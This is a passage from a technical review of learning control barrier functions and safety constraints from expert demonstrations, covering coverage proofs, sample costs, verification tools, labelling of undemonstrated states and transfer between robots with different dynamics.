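The algorithm also needs states where h is negative, and the expert supplied none. It therefore surrounds D with a thin layer and labels points in that layer unsafe, although nobody observed danger there and many of these states may be harmless. These labels keep the edge of the learned safe set inside D. The points need no actions, so a computer can generate them on a grid.

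The learned h then has to satisfy three constraints:

- h(sᵢ) ≥ γ_safe at expert states well inside D
- h(sᵢ) ≤ −γ_unsafe at the sampled points in the layer
- ḣ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + α(h(sᵢ)) ≥ γ_dyn at every expert state

ḣ(s, a) is the rate at which h changes when the system takes action a in state s. The last constraint is the continuous-time barrier condition with a margin γ_dyn. The positive numbers γ_safe and γ_unsafe are also margins. The γ_safe constraint leaves out expert states close to the layer so that h can fall from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe without becoming too steep.

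If h is a weighted sum of fixed functions and α is linear, finding the smoothest h that meets these constraints is a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably. If h is a neural network, the algorithm adds penalties for violated constraints to the training objective. Training can end with some constraints still violated, so the designer has to check them afterwards.

### Why a finite number of points is enough

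The proof uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a function can change with distance: |h(s) − h(s′)| ≤ L‖s − s′‖. Take any state s in the layer. If the sampled points are dense enough, one of them, sᵢ, lies within a distance ε̄ of s. Then

h(s) ≤ h(sᵢ) + Lε̄ ≤ −γ_unsafe + Lε̄,

which is negative whenever ε̄ < γ_unsafe/L. This makes h negative throughout the layer, including at all the states between the samples. By the same argument, h is at least zero in the balls around the inner expert states if ε ≤ γ_safe/L.

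The barrier condition requires a suitable action in every state, so establishing it takes one more step. Let q(s, a) = ḣ(s, a) + α(h(s)), and let L_q be its Lipschitz constant when the action is held fixed. If ε ≤ γ_dyn/L_q, the expert's action at sᵢ also satisfies the barrier condition at every state within ε of sᵢ. Every state in D therefore has at least one action that satisfies the condition, namely the expert's action at the nearest expert state.

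Under these conditions, the theorem states that h is a valid control barrier function on D. The set where h ≥ 0 contains the balls around the inner expert states and lies inside D. A controller that enforces the barrier condition keeps the system in that set, and drives it towards the set if it starts elsewhere in D.

The constraint on γ_dyn also affects which demonstrations are useful. It is easiest to satisfy when the expert's actions move the system directly away from the edge of the safe set. A driver who sometimes drifts towards the edge of a lane and steers back is more informative here than one who always drives down the middle.

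### The conditions in numbers

Robey and colleagues checked every condition on a simulated system with two state variables, where a state is safe if both are at most 1. The expert followed circles with radii of 0.267, 0.3 and 0.333. Further demonstrations showed how to return to this ring from outside and from inside. The points labelled unsafe lay on circles with radii of 0.1 and 0.5.

| Condition | Margin | Spacing | Fastest change allowed |
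|---|---|---|---|
| h is not negative around inner expert states | 0.1 | 0.01666 | 6 |
| h is negative in the layer | 0.3 | 0.0333 | just under 9 |
| The barrier condition holds in D | 0.01 | 0.01666 | 0.6 |

The last column is the margin divided by the spacing. Between radius 0.333 and radius 0.5, h has to fall from at least 0.1 to at most −0.3, which requires an average slope of at least 2.4. The limits of 6 and 9 are well above that. The barrier condition is much tighter, since q may change by only 0.6 per unit of distance.

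The learned safe set was a ring between radii of about 0.233 and 0.4. The covered region D was a ring between about 0.133 and 0.467, so the method certified roughly half of D's area. Both rings are tiny compared with the true safe region, which is unbounded in two directions.

The centre of the ring is also safe, yet the method labels points there unsafe. According to the paper, the designer can count the centre as safe and drop these artificial unsafe points, because any path from the centre to a failure state has to cross the ring, and once the system is in the ring, the controller can keep it there. This extends the guarantee to states with no data, but only if the designer already knows that nothing in the centre is dangerous.

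### Good behaviour outside the covered region

In the tests, the controller tried to follow circles of various radii while the barrier condition corrected its actions. At a radius of 0.3, it reproduced the expert's path. From every other starting point, the system converged to the learned safe set, even when it began well outside D. The paper suggests that the smoothness conditions let the barrier generalise far beyond the expert's behaviour.

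The theorem does not support that conclusion, because none of its constraints apply beyond the layer. At radius 0.5, h is at most −0.3 at the sampled points. A function with a slope of 9 could reach zero only 0.033 further out, and the method does not limit the slope there. A safety filter would then treat some unexamined states as safe, even though those states might have no action that satisfies the barrier condition.

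Every test run also started at a point (−r, 0), and all such points are safe in this system. The runs show that the controller could return to the ring from several places, but not whether h would have been negative at an unsafe state outside D.

### The cost of more dimensions

Covering a region of diameter r with points spaced ε apart takes on the order of (r/ε)ᵈ samples, where d is the number of state variables. With r = 1 and the spacing from the planar example, each extra variable multiplies the number of samples by 60.

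| State variables | Order of samples needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 216,000 |
| 4 | 13 million |
| 6 | 47 billion |

Collecting 47 billion samples would take almost 15 years of recording an expert 100 times a second, day and night. This estimate is optimistic because consecutive samples lie close together and add little coverage.

Robey and colleagues reply that experts visit only a small part of the state space, so the region to cover is much smaller than the whole. If r falls from 1 to 0.1, the six-variable figure falls from 47 billion to about 47,000. But the guarantee then applies only to that smaller region, and a robot on an unfamiliar route may soon leave it.

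Guarantees based on random samples also need many more samples as the number of state variables grows. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) derives a bound on the worst error over a region. The uncertain part of that bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(d+2)), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of state variables. Halving the uncertain part takes 16 times as many samples with two state variables and 256 times as many with six.

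A neural network's Lipschitz constant is also hard to compute. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove this even for very simple networks with one hidden layer whose outputs are added together. Deciding whether such a network's constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, the extra computation needed for greater accuracy also grows sharply with the number of inputs.

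The theorem needs only an upper bound on L, and multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices gives one quickly. That bound is usually far too high. If it is ten times the true value, the samples have to be ten times closer together, so a system with six state variables needs a million times as many samples.

### Two aircraft

Robey and colleagues also tested the method on a problem with six state variables, the positions and headings of two simulated aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. In one version, the demonstrations came from a controller that used a hand-derived barrier function and flew the aircraft from 400 random starting points. In the other, they came from people steering both aircraft in a browser game.

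The test flights started with the aircraft facing each other, so that they would have collided under the ordinary controller. The barriers learned from both sets of demonstrations kept them apart every time. The learned barriers were more cautious than the hand-derived one, which allowed the aircraft to pass closer together.

These results are encouraging, particularly for the human demonstrations, which no existing barrier had influenced. But the evidence is a set of successful flights, whereas the researchers checked the theorem's conditions for the planar system. Covering six dimensions at the planar example's spacing would require more than 100 million data points from each of the 400 demonstration flights.

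The aircraft barrier also learned from more than safe demonstrations. The researchers used the separation rule to choose its unsafe examples, which were states with the aircraft less than 0.55 units apart. The algorithm had to learn how to respect a known rule given the aircraft's dynamics, which was easier than inferring an unknown rule would have been.

### Errors in the model and the camera

The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the dynamics and the current state, which real robots lack. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extended it to systems with bounded errors in both. The designer supplies an approximate model, with limits Δ_f and Δ_g on its errors, and a program that estimates the state from sensor data to within Δ_s. The barrier condition becomes

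ḣ_model + α(h) ≥ ‖∇h‖(Δ_f + Δ_g‖a‖) + CΔ_s.

The left side is the usual condition, calculated from the model and the estimated state. The right side is a margin for errors. ‖∇h‖ is the steepness of h, and C bounds how much the condition can change when the state estimate is wrong. If both model errors are at most 0.1, the steepness is 1 and the action has size 0.5, the model errors alone require a margin of 0.15.

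Perception errors also weaken the coverage argument. In the original theorem, denser demonstrations can make ε as small as necessary. In the extended version, the relevant distance is proportional to ε + Δ_s, so more demonstrations cannot reduce it below a minimum set by Δ_s. In the paper's camera experiment, Δ_s was 0.1 and γ_dyn was 0.01. With these values, the theorem's conditions limit the change in q to less than 0.1 per unit of state, even with unlimited data, whereas the planar example allowed 0.6.

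The algorithm also chooses unsafe points differently, because surrounding D with a layer is difficult when D has a complicated shape. Instead, it relabels some of the expert's own states as unsafe. For each state, it counts how many others have that state among their 200 nearest neighbours, and it labels states with low counts unsafe. States at the edge of the data tend to have low counts. In the experiments, the algorithm relabelled 40% of the expert's states, although the expert had passed through all of them safely.

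The researchers tested the method on lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator. The state had four variables: the car's speed, an internal value of its speed controller, its distance from the intended path and its heading error. The expert, a conventional steering controller with exact knowledge of the state, provided demonstrations from a left turn on one course.

Given exact state information, the learned controller ran from many starting positions on the training course and on a course not used in training. One run on the new course ended in a collision. In a second version, a neural network estimated the car's distance from the path from dashboard camera images, while the other three variables remained exact. This controller fell further short of the expert's performance on both courses.

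The theorem applies only if all its conditions hold, so the collision does not contradict it. Lindemann and colleagues ask that the conditions hold "satisfactorily" and acknowledge that meeting all of them may be impossible in practice. The perception limit is especially uncertain. They set it to 0.1 and showed the network's accuracy on training images, but the guarantee holds only if the limit is met for every image the car might encounter, including those on a new road.

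### Checking the barrier directly

Recent work reduces the burden of sampling but does not remove it. The constraints on h concern a known function and known dynamics, so a computer can check them at states that no expert visited. The proof therefore does not need dense demonstrations, but the computation still rises steeply with the number of state variables.

In *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025) keep the epsilon-net argument but vary the spacing between points. The points have to be close together only near the edge of the safe set, where h can fall only slightly. In their two-variable example, the spacing could be more than ten times wider in the interior than at the edge. This cut the number of points from 2,788,210 to 273,676, and the check took 15 seconds. They note that the number of points needed still grows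 exponentially with the number of state variables.

Their proof requires upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants. One method they suggest for the dynamics is to sample many pairs of states and take the steepest change found, but this gives only a lower bound. If the samples miss a steeper change, the certificate could be wrong.

A method that accepts some risk of failure can need far fewer samples. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) compares its method with an earlier one based on Lipschitz constants, using a two-variable model of an electric motor. The earlier method needed 257,149 samples and about 12 minutes. The new one needed 1,000 samples and less than a second, but it only limits the risk of a safety failure to 1%, with 99% confidence.

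Other methods check whole regions instead of sample points. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. For each region, it uses the network's weights to calculate upper and lower limits on h and on the barrier condition. If the limits prove that the constraints hold, every state in the region passes. If they prove a violation, the barrier is invalid. Otherwise the program splits the region in two and tries again, so most of the computation happens near the edge of the safe set.

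The six benchmarks had two to four state variables. Five took between 2 seconds and 2.5 minutes on an ordinary graphics card, while the hardest took 36 minutes and required more than three million regions. An older type of solver took over ten minutes on the easiest benchmark and timed out on two others.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, check only the boundary of the safe set, since a system cannot leave the set without crossing it. They study systems with a fixed controller and use ReLU networks for the barrier function h, which divide the state space into regions where h is linear. Their program finds one region that the boundary crosses, then follows the boundary through neighbouring regions until it has checked them all.

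This method handled six state variables, but only with very small networks. It took about 6 minutes on a network with two layers of 8 units and almost 9 hours on one with two layers of 12. The aircraft barrier had two layers of 64 units. Of the 24 trained networks tested, 7 were invalid, which is strong evidence that successful training alone does not make a barrier trustworthy.

Training can also include the check. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on sets of states instead of single points, so that a network is valid as soon as training converges. The paper finds that the required network size depends more on the complexity of the dynamics than on the number of state variables. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives guarantees over a whole region for systems with random disturbances. It finds valid certificates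 for problems with three to five variables where an earlier method found none, and reports five variables as its current limit.

All these checks need a description of the failure set, or at least of a region known to be safe. The separation rule provides such a description for the aircraft. When the constraint must be learned from demonstrations, a verifier cannot detect that h is positive inside a wall.

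## How should a learner label states that nobody demonstrated?

Safe demonstrations contain no unsafe states, so many methods label some states unsafe without observing harm there. The rule for choosing these states largely determines which states the resulting safety filter blocks.

Suppose a driver's recordings all lie between 0.5 m and 3 m from a wall, and the floor beyond 3 m is open and safe. A good rule would label states close to the wall unsafe, but not those on the open floor.

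### Where the unsafe labels come from

Robey and colleagues used a layer of artificial unsafe samples. In a variation on this method, Lindemann and colleagues relabel recorded states at the edge of the data as unsafe. In the example, the data have one edge at 0.5 m and another at 3 m. The rule applies to both edges, so it keeps the robot away from the wall but also keeps it out of the open floor.

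*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) also uses the expert's actions. The method first trains a model to predict what the expert does in each state, which is called behaviour cloning. At each recorded state, it then draws random actions and keeps those to which the model assigns low probability. It predicts the state that each of these actions would lead to after one time step and labels that state unsafe. For example, a driver 0.5 m from the wall never steers towards it, so the state at 0.4 m is labelled unsafe. If the driver always turned back at 3 m, the state at 3.1 m is labelled unsafe too.

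The resulting in-distribution barrier function (iDBF) is meant to keep a system in familiar states, and it worked well in two simulated tasks with camera images. In one, a car drove round a corridor with four right-angle turns under a reference controller, which pursues the task without regard to safety and in this case just drove straight ahead. The car spent 81% of its time in contact with a wall without a filter and 1.6% with the iDBF. A simpler filter, which rejected unlikely actions one step at a time, reduced contact to 8.8% at its best setting, where it altered the controller's actions 2.7 times as much as the iDBF did. Castañeda and colleagues offer no guarantee, because training enforces the barrier conditions only at sampled states.

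Yang and Sibai apply the refused-shortcut argument by labelling states unsafe if a reference controller enters them and the expert avoids them. If the controller heads for a point behind the wall, it enters the last half metre before the wall, where the expert never went, so those states get the unsafe label. The controller's route does not go beyond 3 m, so the open floor there gets no label.

### How ICL-CBF works

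Yang and Sibai call their barrier an ICL-CBF. Their algorithm needs the expert's recordings, the reference controller and the system's dynamics. It trains two networks, a constraint function c that supplies labels and a barrier function h that learns from them. Both start at zero everywhere. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the reference controller without a filter from random starting states.
2. Label each state it visits unsafe if c is at least a threshold δ, and safe otherwise.
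3. Train h to be positive on the safe states and negative on the unsafe ones, and to satisfy the barrier condition along safe moves.
4. Run the reference controller again, this time with h as a safety filter.
5. Retrain c towards 1 on the states from step 4 and towards −1 on the expert's states.

In the first round, c is zero everywhere, so every state counts as safe and the controller drives into the wall. Step 5 then raises c there because the expert never went to those states. In the next round, h learns to turn the controller away. The last round stops after step 3 and returns h.

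The retraining in step 5 minimises squared errors, so if the filtered controller visits a place n times and the expert visits it m times, the best value of c there is (n − m)/(n + m). With δ = 0.6, which Yang and Sibai used for two of their four tasks, a place is labelled unsafe once the controller's visits outnumber the expert's by four to one. With δ = 0.3, a ratio of about 1.9 is enough. A place the expert visited can therefore still be labelled unsafe, and Yang and Sibai report that results are highly sensitive to δ.

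Retraining h in every round is slow, so the main experiments used a shortcut. Until the last round, the program searched a grid of actions for the one closest to the controller's choice that would not lead to a state with c ≥ δ.

### Two kinds of error

The comparison covered four simulated systems. The single integrator is a point robot whose actions set its velocity directly, and the Dubins car moves at constant speed and can only steer. The other two are an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that must avoid the ground. The last column gives results for a barrier trained with true safety labels.

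| System | Edge-of-data method: collisions / successes (%) | ICL-CBF: collisions / successes (%) | True labels: collisions / successes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single integrator | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Dubins car | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The iDBF collided in 2.8% of runs on the pendulum and 65.7% on the quadrotor. Removing the shortcut from ICL-CBF reduced its collision rate on the quadrotor from 17.1% to 9.3%, but training took about 25% longer.

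The set-up favoured ICL-CBF. Yang and Sibai created the expert by adding a safety filter to the reference controller, so every detour had a safety reason, as their method assumes. A human driver who took detours out of habit would have supplied worse labels. The rival methods also had no access to the reference controller, from which ICL-CBF gets its extra information.

On the single integrator, the edge-of-data method marked part of the region the expert had driven through as unsafe, so the robot never hit the obstacle but rarely reached its goal. ICL-CBF had a milder version of this problem. The expert's paths were concentrated around the obstacle, and the learned constraint also marked the floor farther away as unsafe.

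A method can also accept dangerous states that lie close to the data. Suppose a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² is 0.6 m from a wall. At 1 m/s it needs 0.5 m to stop, so it is safe, but at 1.2 m/s it needs 0.72 m and will crash. If the recordings contain the slower state and no unsafe label falls near the faster one, a smooth h will probably be positive at both. In the pendulum test, the iDBF and the edge-of-data method both let the pendulum pass through the failure set on its way to the goal.

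Rejecting safe states can cause collisions when the system cannot stop. An overcautious filter leaves a single integrator standing still, because it can stop at once. But a Dubins car has to keep moving, so a filter that wrongly steers it away from open floor may steer it towards the obstacle. Such wrong rejections may account for some of the 69.3%, alongside dangerous states that the filter accepted.

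### Why more data can produce contradictory labels

The unlikely-action rule works badly when demonstrations are close together. Suppose two recorded paths run side by side, 5 cm apart, and the robot can move 10 cm per step. The first path contains no sideways moves, so a sideways move is unlikely there. But half a step sideways lands on the second path. That state is then labelled both safe, because an expert drove through it, and unsafe, because an unlikely action leads to it.

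In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) train a network whose output h should be positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. In their two-dimensional navigation task, the penalty for a safe label was 0.2 − h and the penalty for an unsafe label was 1.2 × (0.2 + h), each counted only when positive. If a state carries both labels equally often, these add up to 0.44 + 0.2h for h between −0.2 and 0.2. The total is smallest at h = −0.2, so training pushes the network to classify the state as unsafe even though the expert visited it.

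In that task, the iDBF reached the goal in fewer than 10% of runs with each of three controllers, and with one controller it collided in every run. An ordinary barrier trained on true labels reached the goal in more than 91% of runs without a collision. When the robot had to navigate from images, the iDBF reached the goal in at least 94% of runs, which Tabbara and Sibai attribute to the greater distance between recorded images, but it still collided in 10% to 80% of runs.

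Lindemann and colleagues avoid such conflicts by dropping the safe label from any state closer than (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L to an unsafe point. With both margins at 0.2 and a slope limit L of 4, this buffer is 0.1 wide. The buffer shrinks the certified safe set, and it doesn't help when the method wrongly detects an edge in the data. On the pendulum, the method labelled states near the goal unsafe, although they lay in the middle of the data.

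### Lowering the score of unfamiliar states

An offline learner trains on a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect new rollouts to check its predictions about unfamiliar states, so many offline methods assume the worst about those states. Tabbara and Sibai adapted this idea from conservative Q-learning, an algorithm that lowers the estimated value of actions absent from the data.

Their data include both safe and unsafe states with correct labels, which safe demonstrations alone would not provide. From each safe state, the algorithm samples random actions, predicts the next states s′ᵥ and adds a penalty proportional to

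τ ln Σ exp(h(s′ᵥ)/τ).

This is a smoothed maximum of h over the predicted states, with τ setting the smoothness. Training lowers it by reducing h at whichever of these states scores highest. If that state is also a recorded safe state, its safe label raises h again. At a state with no recording nearby, little counteracts the penalty. The method therefore ranks unfamiliar states below familiar ones without labelling them unsafe, which avoids a direct contradiction between labels.

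In the image task, collisions occurred in 1.3% of runs on average with the conservative barrier, compared with 14% for the same barrier without the penalty. Runs with the penalty also reached the goal more often. The researchers also tested two simulated walking and swimming robots that had to stay below a speed limit. The table gives their cost scores as unsafe time steps per run, averaged over five controllers.

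| Filter | Swimmer | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 15 |
| Ordinary barrier | 47 | 8 |
| Conservative barrier | 12 | 6 |
| iDBF | 102 | 45 |
| All sampled neighbours labelled unsafe | 138 | 20 |

For the last row, Tabbara and Sibai used the most extreme version of the unlikely-action rule, labelling as unsafe every state that a random action could reach in one step. The resulting filter was meant to be very cautious, but it led to more violations than using no filter. A larger network did not solve the problem. These systems have 8 and 11 state variables, so contradictory labels also occur beyond small examples.

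### Learning only from recorded actions

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, criticise conservative barriers for underestimating the true safe set. Their method requires the designer to supply a function ℓ that is negative in the failure set, so it learns how to respect a known constraint. It builds h from the rule

h(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of h(s′)}.

A state's safety is the lower of its current margin and the safety of the best next state reachable from it. Applying this rule repeatedly carries information about a collision back to the states that lead to it.

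The maximum could come from an action nobody recorded, for which h(s′) would be a guess. Tayal and colleagues therefore use only recorded actions and replace the maximum with an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. If three recorded actions from similar states lead to h values of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the average is 0.1, the maximum is 0.4 and the expectile at level 0.9 is about 0.32. This way, one lucky outcome cannot determine the result by itself.

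On a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, 98.3% of runs were safe with this method, and the car could start safely from 92.6% of the sampled states. The figures were 93.6% and 90.9% with the conservative barrier, and 92.9% and 83.3% with the iDBF. The gap in safe starting states between this method and the conservative barrier is small, so the result is only weak evidence that pessimism rules out much safe space. The training data came from 1,500 runs of random driving that started all over the state space, which left few states unfamiliar. With demonstrations from a careful expert, pessimism could rule out much more of the safe space.

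### Pessimism about future reward

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, learn a value Q(s, a) rather than a constraint or a barrier. Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s, and their algorithm, SafeQIL, makes it pessimistic in unfamiliar states. Unlike the offline methods, SafeQIL trains by running its policy in the environment.

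A discriminator estimates the probability φ that a state belongs to the demonstrations. The policy receives the task reward in familiar states, log φ in unfamiliar ones, and a mixture of the two in intermediate states. Log φ is −0.1 when φ = 0.9 and −2.3 when φ = 0.1. The algorithm also penalises any Q value in an unfamiliar state that exceeds the value at the most similar demonstrated state. This discourages the policy from passing through unfamiliar states to reach a large reward, while actions that lead back to familiar states still score well.

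Given 40 human demonstrations per task, SafeQIL reduced safety costs by 30% to 92% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on four simulated navigation and pushing tasks. Its costs still averaged 29 to 70 per run, while the human demonstrators had none, and its average reward was negative on the two hardest tasks. On one task, removing the penalty for unfamiliar states raised the cost from 34 to 45. Removing the cap on Q lowered the average cost to 29 but made it vary much more between training runs.

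SafeQIL and the methods compared with it generally performed worse when given more demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the human demonstrators changed their strategy between recording sessions, which would have given similar states conflicting actions and caps on Q.

### Is it right to treat the unfamiliar as unsafe?

The best reason for caution is that, outside the data, the dynamics model may mispredict where an action leads and h may also misjudge the predicted state. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) builds this caution into the filter by scoring an action's outcome as a failure if the model's uncertainty about the action exceeds a threshold. A separate safety policy then takes over. Refusing a safe action by mistake usually just loses some time, which is better than approving an unsafe one that can destroy the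 robot.

That reasoning assumes that refusing is safe, which is true for a robot that can stop and wait. It also treats an expert's absence from a state as a sign of danger, but absence is good evidence of danger only if the expert had a reason to go there, which ICL-CBF tries to establish. If a trustworthy reference controller exists, the comparison above supports using it. Otherwise, lowering the scores of unfamiliar states has worked better than labelling them unsafe.

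Neither approach settles what to do when every action leads somewhere unfamiliar. Suppose a crate falls in front of a moving car that learned from demonstrations without emergency stops or swerves. Braking, swerving and driving on are all unfamiliar, but not equally dangerous. A filter that scores actions by familiarity may rank their danger in the wrong order or give them all the same score.

The methods handle this case in different ways. The simpler filters that Castañeda and colleagues used for comparison sampled 200 actions, and if none was familiar enough, they applied the reference controller's action unchanged. In their speed-limit tests, Tabbara and Sibai chose the available action closest to satisfying the barrier condition. Tayal and colleagues let the filter break the condition by an amount δ, here a slack variable, and minimise

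‖a − a_ref‖² + λδ²,

where a_ref is the reference controller's action and λ sets the penalty for breaking the condition. If all actions break it equally, δ is the same for each, and the filter returns a_ref. For the car, that could mean driving into the crate. Tayal and colleagues report that δ stayed close to zero throughout their experiments, so those experiments hardly tested this situation.

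## Does a learned constraint hold when the task, robot or dynamics change?

A constraint learned from one robot's demonstrations usually depends on how that robot moves. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning (ICL) recovers the backward reachable tube instead of the failure set. The tube is the set of states from which the expert can no longer avoid failure. It depends on the robot's dynamics, so a constraint that is correct for the expert's robot can be wrong for another.

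### Why ICL recovers the tube

A driver who never hits a tree also never enters a state from which hitting one is unavoidable. The tube is the set of all such states, including the collisions themselves, so a driver who stays out of it never hits a tree. "Avoid the trees" and "avoid the tube" therefore produce the same driving, and nobody can tell from recordings which rule the driver follows.

To find out which one ICL picks, Qadri and colleagues analyse a single round of a simplified algorithm. The learner first trains without any constraint and keeps some randomness, so it visits every state. The algorithm then looks for the function c that best separates the learner's states from the expert's, which is

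c(s) = ln(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ measures how often each of them visits state s. If the learner spends 4% of its time in a state and the expert 1%, c is ln 4, or about 1.4. If the expert never goes there, c is infinite. The expert never enters the tube, so c is infinite everywhere inside it.

For c to be infinite only in the tube, the expert must visit every state outside it, because the formula also forbids any safe state that the expert misses. The theorem assumes this coverage by giving the expert some randomness too, and it also assumes a perfect solver. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage is hard to guarantee and suggest pooling demonstrations from many tasks. An algorithm that prefers small constraints could learn a different constraint, because any set that contains the failure set and lies within the tube fits the demonstrations equally well.

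In the experiment, two simulated cars drove around a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed them at a speed of up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car could reverse at 0.9, while the other could reverse at only 0.1 and had less than half the steering range. The algorithm learned from about 200 start-goal pairs. For comparison, the researchers computed each car's tube from the known obstacle on a grid of eight million points.

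The constraint learned for each car resembled that car's tube, and the researchers attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the expert's coverage. The less agile car had the larger tube, and the agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Earlier ICL studies commonly used agile systems, which gave the impression that ICL recovers the failure set.

### Two cars and one wall

Suppose two cars drive straight at a wall and cannot steer. The new car brakes at up to 8 m/s² and the old one at up to 4 m/s². A car with speed v and maximum braking b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop.

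| Speed (m/s) | New car's stopping distance (m) | Old car's stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 25 | 50 |
| 30 | 56.25 | 112.5 |

At 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall, the new car can stop with 15 m to spare, but the old car will crash. Let x be the distance to the wall and v the car's speed. In the ideal case, ICL learns to forbid states with x < v²/16 from the new car's demonstrations, and states with x < v²/8 from the old car's.

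The new car's constraint is too loose for the old car. A filter that brakes only at the edge of the allowed set would let the old car come within 25 m of the wall at 20 m/s. Even with full braking from there, it would hit the wall at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 25), or about 14 m/s. The function h = x − v²/16 is not a control barrier function for the old car. When that car brakes fully, h changes at a rate of −v + v/2 = −v/2, so it keeps falling at the edge of the set, where the barrier condition requires that it not fall.

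The old car's constraint is too strict for the new car, which would have to start braking 50 m from the wall when it needs only 25 m to stop. If the new car started 40 m away at 20 m/s, it would already violate the constraint, although it could easily stop.

A loose constraint is less dangerous if the robot plans ahead. Suppose the old car predicts its motion with its own brakes and rejects any plan that ever enters the new car's forbidden set. It then has to start braking 50 m away, because braking later would take it into that set before it stopped. The planner supplies the information about the old car's brakes that the constraint lacks.

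Qadri and colleagues expect a planner to be overcautious when the constraint comes from a moderately agile robot and the new robot is less agile. The braking example contradicts this, since the old car starts braking at exactly its own stopping distance. The borrowed constraint rules out no extra plans whenever the first robot's tube lies inside the second's, because any plan that keeps the second robot out of its own tube also keeps it out of the smaller one. Overcaution is a problem when the constraint comes from the less agile robot instead.

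### Early tests on other robots

Before this theory existed, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a constraint learned from one simulated robot would transfer to others. The first robot was the Ant, which has four legs and 113 state variables and was not allowed to go more than 3 units backwards from its starting area. They then applied the learned constraint to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a Point robot rewarded for moving in a circle that ran through the forbidden region.

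The Point robot has no legs, so most of the Ant's state variables do not apply to it. The researchers therefore retrained the constraint using only the Ant's x and y coordinates.

They compared their method with a simple classifier and with a version of generative adversarial imitation learning that also received the task reward. On both new robots, only their method led to expert-level reward. The two baselines caused no violations but earned less reward than a robot trained without any constraint, even though the test ended an episode as soon as a robot broke the rule.

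The baselines' robots never entered the forbidden region, but a robot that stands still wouldn't either, so this isn't evidence that the baselines had learned where the region begins. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the baselines' constraints were too restrictive. On the original Ant, the imitation baseline had matched their method on reward and violations, so its weakness appeared only after transfer.

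The test was also easier because the rule concerned only position and the same boundary applied to every robot. Success here is little evidence that a constraint would transfer between robots with very different stopping distances.

### Separating the constraint from the task

A constraint can also fail on a new task if the algorithm has not separated it from the old task's reward. Some methods learn a correction to the reward instead of a separate constraint. Suppose a dangerous shortcut earns the robot 10 points and the correction subtracts 15. The robot avoids the shortcut on the old task, but it will take the shortcut if a new task raises those earnings to 20 points.

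Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a change in the reward or the dynamics can cancel out a transferred correction, whereas a separate cost function preserves safety in the critical regions that the old and new environments share. The separate cost function is harder to learn, with an upper bound on the number of samples that is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², ignoring other constants. This factor is 100 when γ = 0.9.

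Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, separate the two when the task reward is unknown. Their method, transferable constraint learning (TCL), assumes that the expert's overall reward r is the sum of a task reward r_p and a remainder r_c, which represents the constraint. The designer lists features that describe the task, such as the distance to the goal. TCL then works as follows:

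1. Use inverse reinforcement learning to infer r from the demonstrations.
2. Find the r_p, built only from the task features, whose policy is closest to the policy for r.
3. Treat the remainder, r_c = r − r_p, as the constraint.
4. In a new environment, train a policy on a new task reward and penalise it when −r_c exceeds the highest value found in the demonstrations.

Step 2 fits the task reward to as much of the behaviour as possible, which leaves less of the task in the constraint. But anything the task features cannot express ends up in the remainder. For example, if an expert moves slowly for reasons unrelated to safety, TCL may treat slowness as part of the constraint.

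The main test used a simulated tray that had to carry an object to a goal without tilting it more than 15°. TCL learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and was then tested in 6,000 environments, half of them with randomly chosen start and goal positions. With two new objects, its success rate reached 89.1%, up to 72% higher than that of the next best method. That method, by Anwar and colleagues, succeeded much less often when the object changed.

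In a separate test across 100 environments, the correlation between the learned constraint and the true task reward was near zero for TCL and high for the other methods. This supports the explanation that task information had leaked into the other methods' constraints. TCL also worked on a real robot arm, which learned with a bar-shaped object and then carried a T-shaped one.

### Rules about the order of events

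Some constraints depend on what has already happened. For instance, a robot may have to avoid a blue area until it has reached a green one. A function of the robot's current position alone cannot express this constraint, because the same position is forbidden before the robot reaches the green area and allowed afterwards.

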